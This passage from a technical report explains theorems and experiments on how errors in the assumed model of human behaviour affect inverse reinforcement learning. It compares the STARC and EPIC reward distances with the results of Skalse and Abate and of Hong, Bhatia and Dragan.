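*J*₁(*π*₁) − *J*₁(*π*₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂),

where *U* is a constant that depends on the environment and on the STARC distance *d*. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the bound limits the share of the possible reward that the machine can lose. There is also a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, that some pair of policies always reaches. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both guarantees can differ from a STARC distance only by a factor between two fixed constants.

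We standardise the rewards for the three benches by subtracting the average from each list. The visitor's real values of 3, 2 and 0 become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and the inferred values become 1.39, −0.69 and −0.69. After we scale both lists to length 1, half the straight-line distance between them is 0.35. The machine could choose the wet bench over the sunny one, which would lose 2 of the 3 points between the best and worst benches.

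Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. They calculated how well each measure correlated with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the most similar STARC distance. Using a different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

STARC was less reliable in a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, where its distances had to be estimated from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The rewards ranked in the expected order, but the estimates were much too inaccurate for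 the loss bound to be useful.

### How sensitive the inference is

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced equivalence between rewards in their definition with a distance of at most *ε*. They used the version of STARC from the bench example, which runs from 0 for rewards that order policies the same way to 1 for rewards that order them in the opposite way. The lemma carries over, so the assumed model is robust when the real person behaves as the model predicts for a reward at most *ε* from the real one. This applies to Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents. Optimal behaviour doesn't determine enough of the order of policies, so for small *ε* the model that assumes it is still not robust to any misspecification.

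They then proved that their guess about nearly correct discount factors was wrong. However close the assumed discount factor is to the real one, no *ε* below 0.5 can be guaranteed, because larger shaping can make up for a smaller difference. In the park example, shaping ten times as large would have the same effect if the discount factors differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01. The same limit holds for transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as typical of nearly unrelated rewards. An error of 0.5 is large, but by their formula it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas unrelated rewards are at 90 degrees and 0.71 apart.

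A wrong temperature or bonus weight remains harmless, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

Limited data inevitably introduces small errors into the observed behaviour. Another theorem shows that a model is robust to these errors exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model has this property for any *ε* below 1, and both Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised behaviour are continuous. For instance, a visitor who chooses the shade 50.1% of the time and one who chooses it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, so their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. Telling them apart would take about a million recorded choices.

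This theorem is less alarming than it looks, because STARC ignores the size of rewards. If *β* = 1, a visitor who chooses the shade 50.1% of the time values it only 0.004 more than the sun, so a mistake about which she prefers would hardly matter to her. Skalse and colleagues have a reason to ignore scale, since the size of a reward has no meaning unless we know the temperature. The theorem on discount factors is harder to dismiss, because large enough shaping can reverse strong preferences as well as weak ones.

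### More favourable conditions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by parameters *θ* and assume that its form is known well enough for the data to determine *θ* uniquely. The observer chooses the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model of behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

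Hong and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, for any data and any assumed model, there is a real behaviour extremely close to the model that makes the squared error in the reward parameters more than half the largest possible. They construct this behaviour by changing the model's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Each interval contains almost no probability, so the behaviour as a whole hardly changes, but the likelihood of the recorded actions changes enormously. They think such a coincidence between a person's biases and the recorded data is unlikely in practice.

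Their second theorem excludes it by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, must curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature *c*. Informally, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/*c* times the average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour. Reducing the divergence therefore tightens the guarantee, but because the bound is on squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter to halve the guaranteed error.

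Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With *k* actions, rewards between −*r* and *r*, and discount factors *γ*₁ and *γ*₂, it is at most

2*kr* |*γ*₁ − *γ*₂| / ((1 − *γ*₁)(1 − *γ*₂)).

The bound goes to 0 as the discount factors approach each other, but it can be very loose. For two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6, while the divergence between choosing the shade 80% of the time and choosing it half the time is 0.19.

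They tested their theory on three small grid worlds, where an agent can stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route past lava to a better goal. The observer has to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about the future. In both cases, small errors in the observer's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred value.

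Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings, then inferred the pad's position from the program's behaviour. They started with a model of a near-optimal player and mixed in more and more of the imitation program. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the researchers inferred only one number, and they improved the model by adding the true behaviour to it.

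Ordinary human biases can cause trouble even without an adversarial construction. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several kinds of irrational people and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person takes a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. An observer who assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby reward is not much worse than the distant one.

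The observer may also be wrong about which options a person had. A household robot that sees a guest drink tea might infer that he prefers it to coffee, when in fact the coffee had run out. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) showed in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that such errors are catastrophic in some cases.

### Why the conclusions differ

Skalse and Abate's guarantees must hold for every possible reward, so a single counterexample refutes them. In the park example, the counterexample was a reward with a bonus of 90 and a penalty of 100 that almost cancel. Few people would explain sitting on a bench this way, and a program that favours simple rewards would probably not choose this reward either. Hong and colleagues exclude such rewards because the only unknown in their setting is the value of a goal, so the observer can't add large bonuses and penalties elsewhere.

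Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. They measure error by the squared distance between parameters, which may not reflect how the reward ranks policies. A small error in a parameter could still have serious consequences in a new environment.

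Statisticians have had a similar disagreement about Bayesian inference. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Owhadi and colleagues, which showed that two very similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and a 2020 paper by Björn Sprungk, which found that inference is stable under a different measure of distance between models. Whether a small error in the model has only a small effect on the conclusions can therefore depend on how one measures the error.

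Skalse and Abate's framework also allows assumptions about which rewards are likely. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of being in a certain set, and the learning program picks a reward from that set whenever one fits. If the model is robust within the set, the inferred reward is close to the true one with at least 95% probability. It is hard to find a set that excludes the harmful rewards but almost certainly contains the true one.

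Skalse and Abate's long 2024 preprint on partial identifiability and misspecification draws on four conference papers to bring this work, the earlier results on ambiguity, and STARC into one framework. The new material includes results for wider classes of policies and a longer treatment of assumptions about the true reward and the learning program.

### Who used the results

The safety motive is explicit in some of these papers. Hong and colleagues begin with the problem of aligning AI systems with what people want. Part of their work was funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety research. Freedman and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop on AI safety. This report includes Skalse and Abate's theorems mainly because of the research programme described in the previous section. Several of the researchers who wrote the STARC paper worked at organisations devoted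 to AI safety or to risks from advanced technology.

This work appeared at the usual venues for inverse reinforcement learning research. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper was published at AAAI, and EPIC and the 2024 sensitivity theorems were published at ICLR.

EPIC has the clearest record of use by other researchers. At ICLR 2022, Blake Wulfe and four colleagues, none of whom wrote the EPIC paper, presented a distance called DARD, which adapts EPIC's method of removing shaping to account for how the environment behaves. Skalse and colleagues later criticised DARD because it comes with no bound on losses and because rewards for impossible events can affect it.

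Apart from the 2025 citation mentioned in the previous section, most of the known follow-up work on the misspecification theorems is by Skalse and Abate. No one has systematically searched later research in robotics or on learning from human preferences, so this report may have missed other researchers' uses of the theorems or STARC.

Researchers also studied wrong models for reasons other than AI safety. In 2021 Luca Viano and colleagues published an algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning that reduces the harm from wrong transition probabilities, two years before Skalse and Abate's first theorems on the subject. In a 2020 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, Andreea Bobu, Anca Dragan and colleagues studied what happens when a robot's list of possible human goals doesn't include the real one. Dragan worked in both robotics and AI safety, and also co-wrote the papers on wrong choice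 sets, irrational people and misspecified human models.
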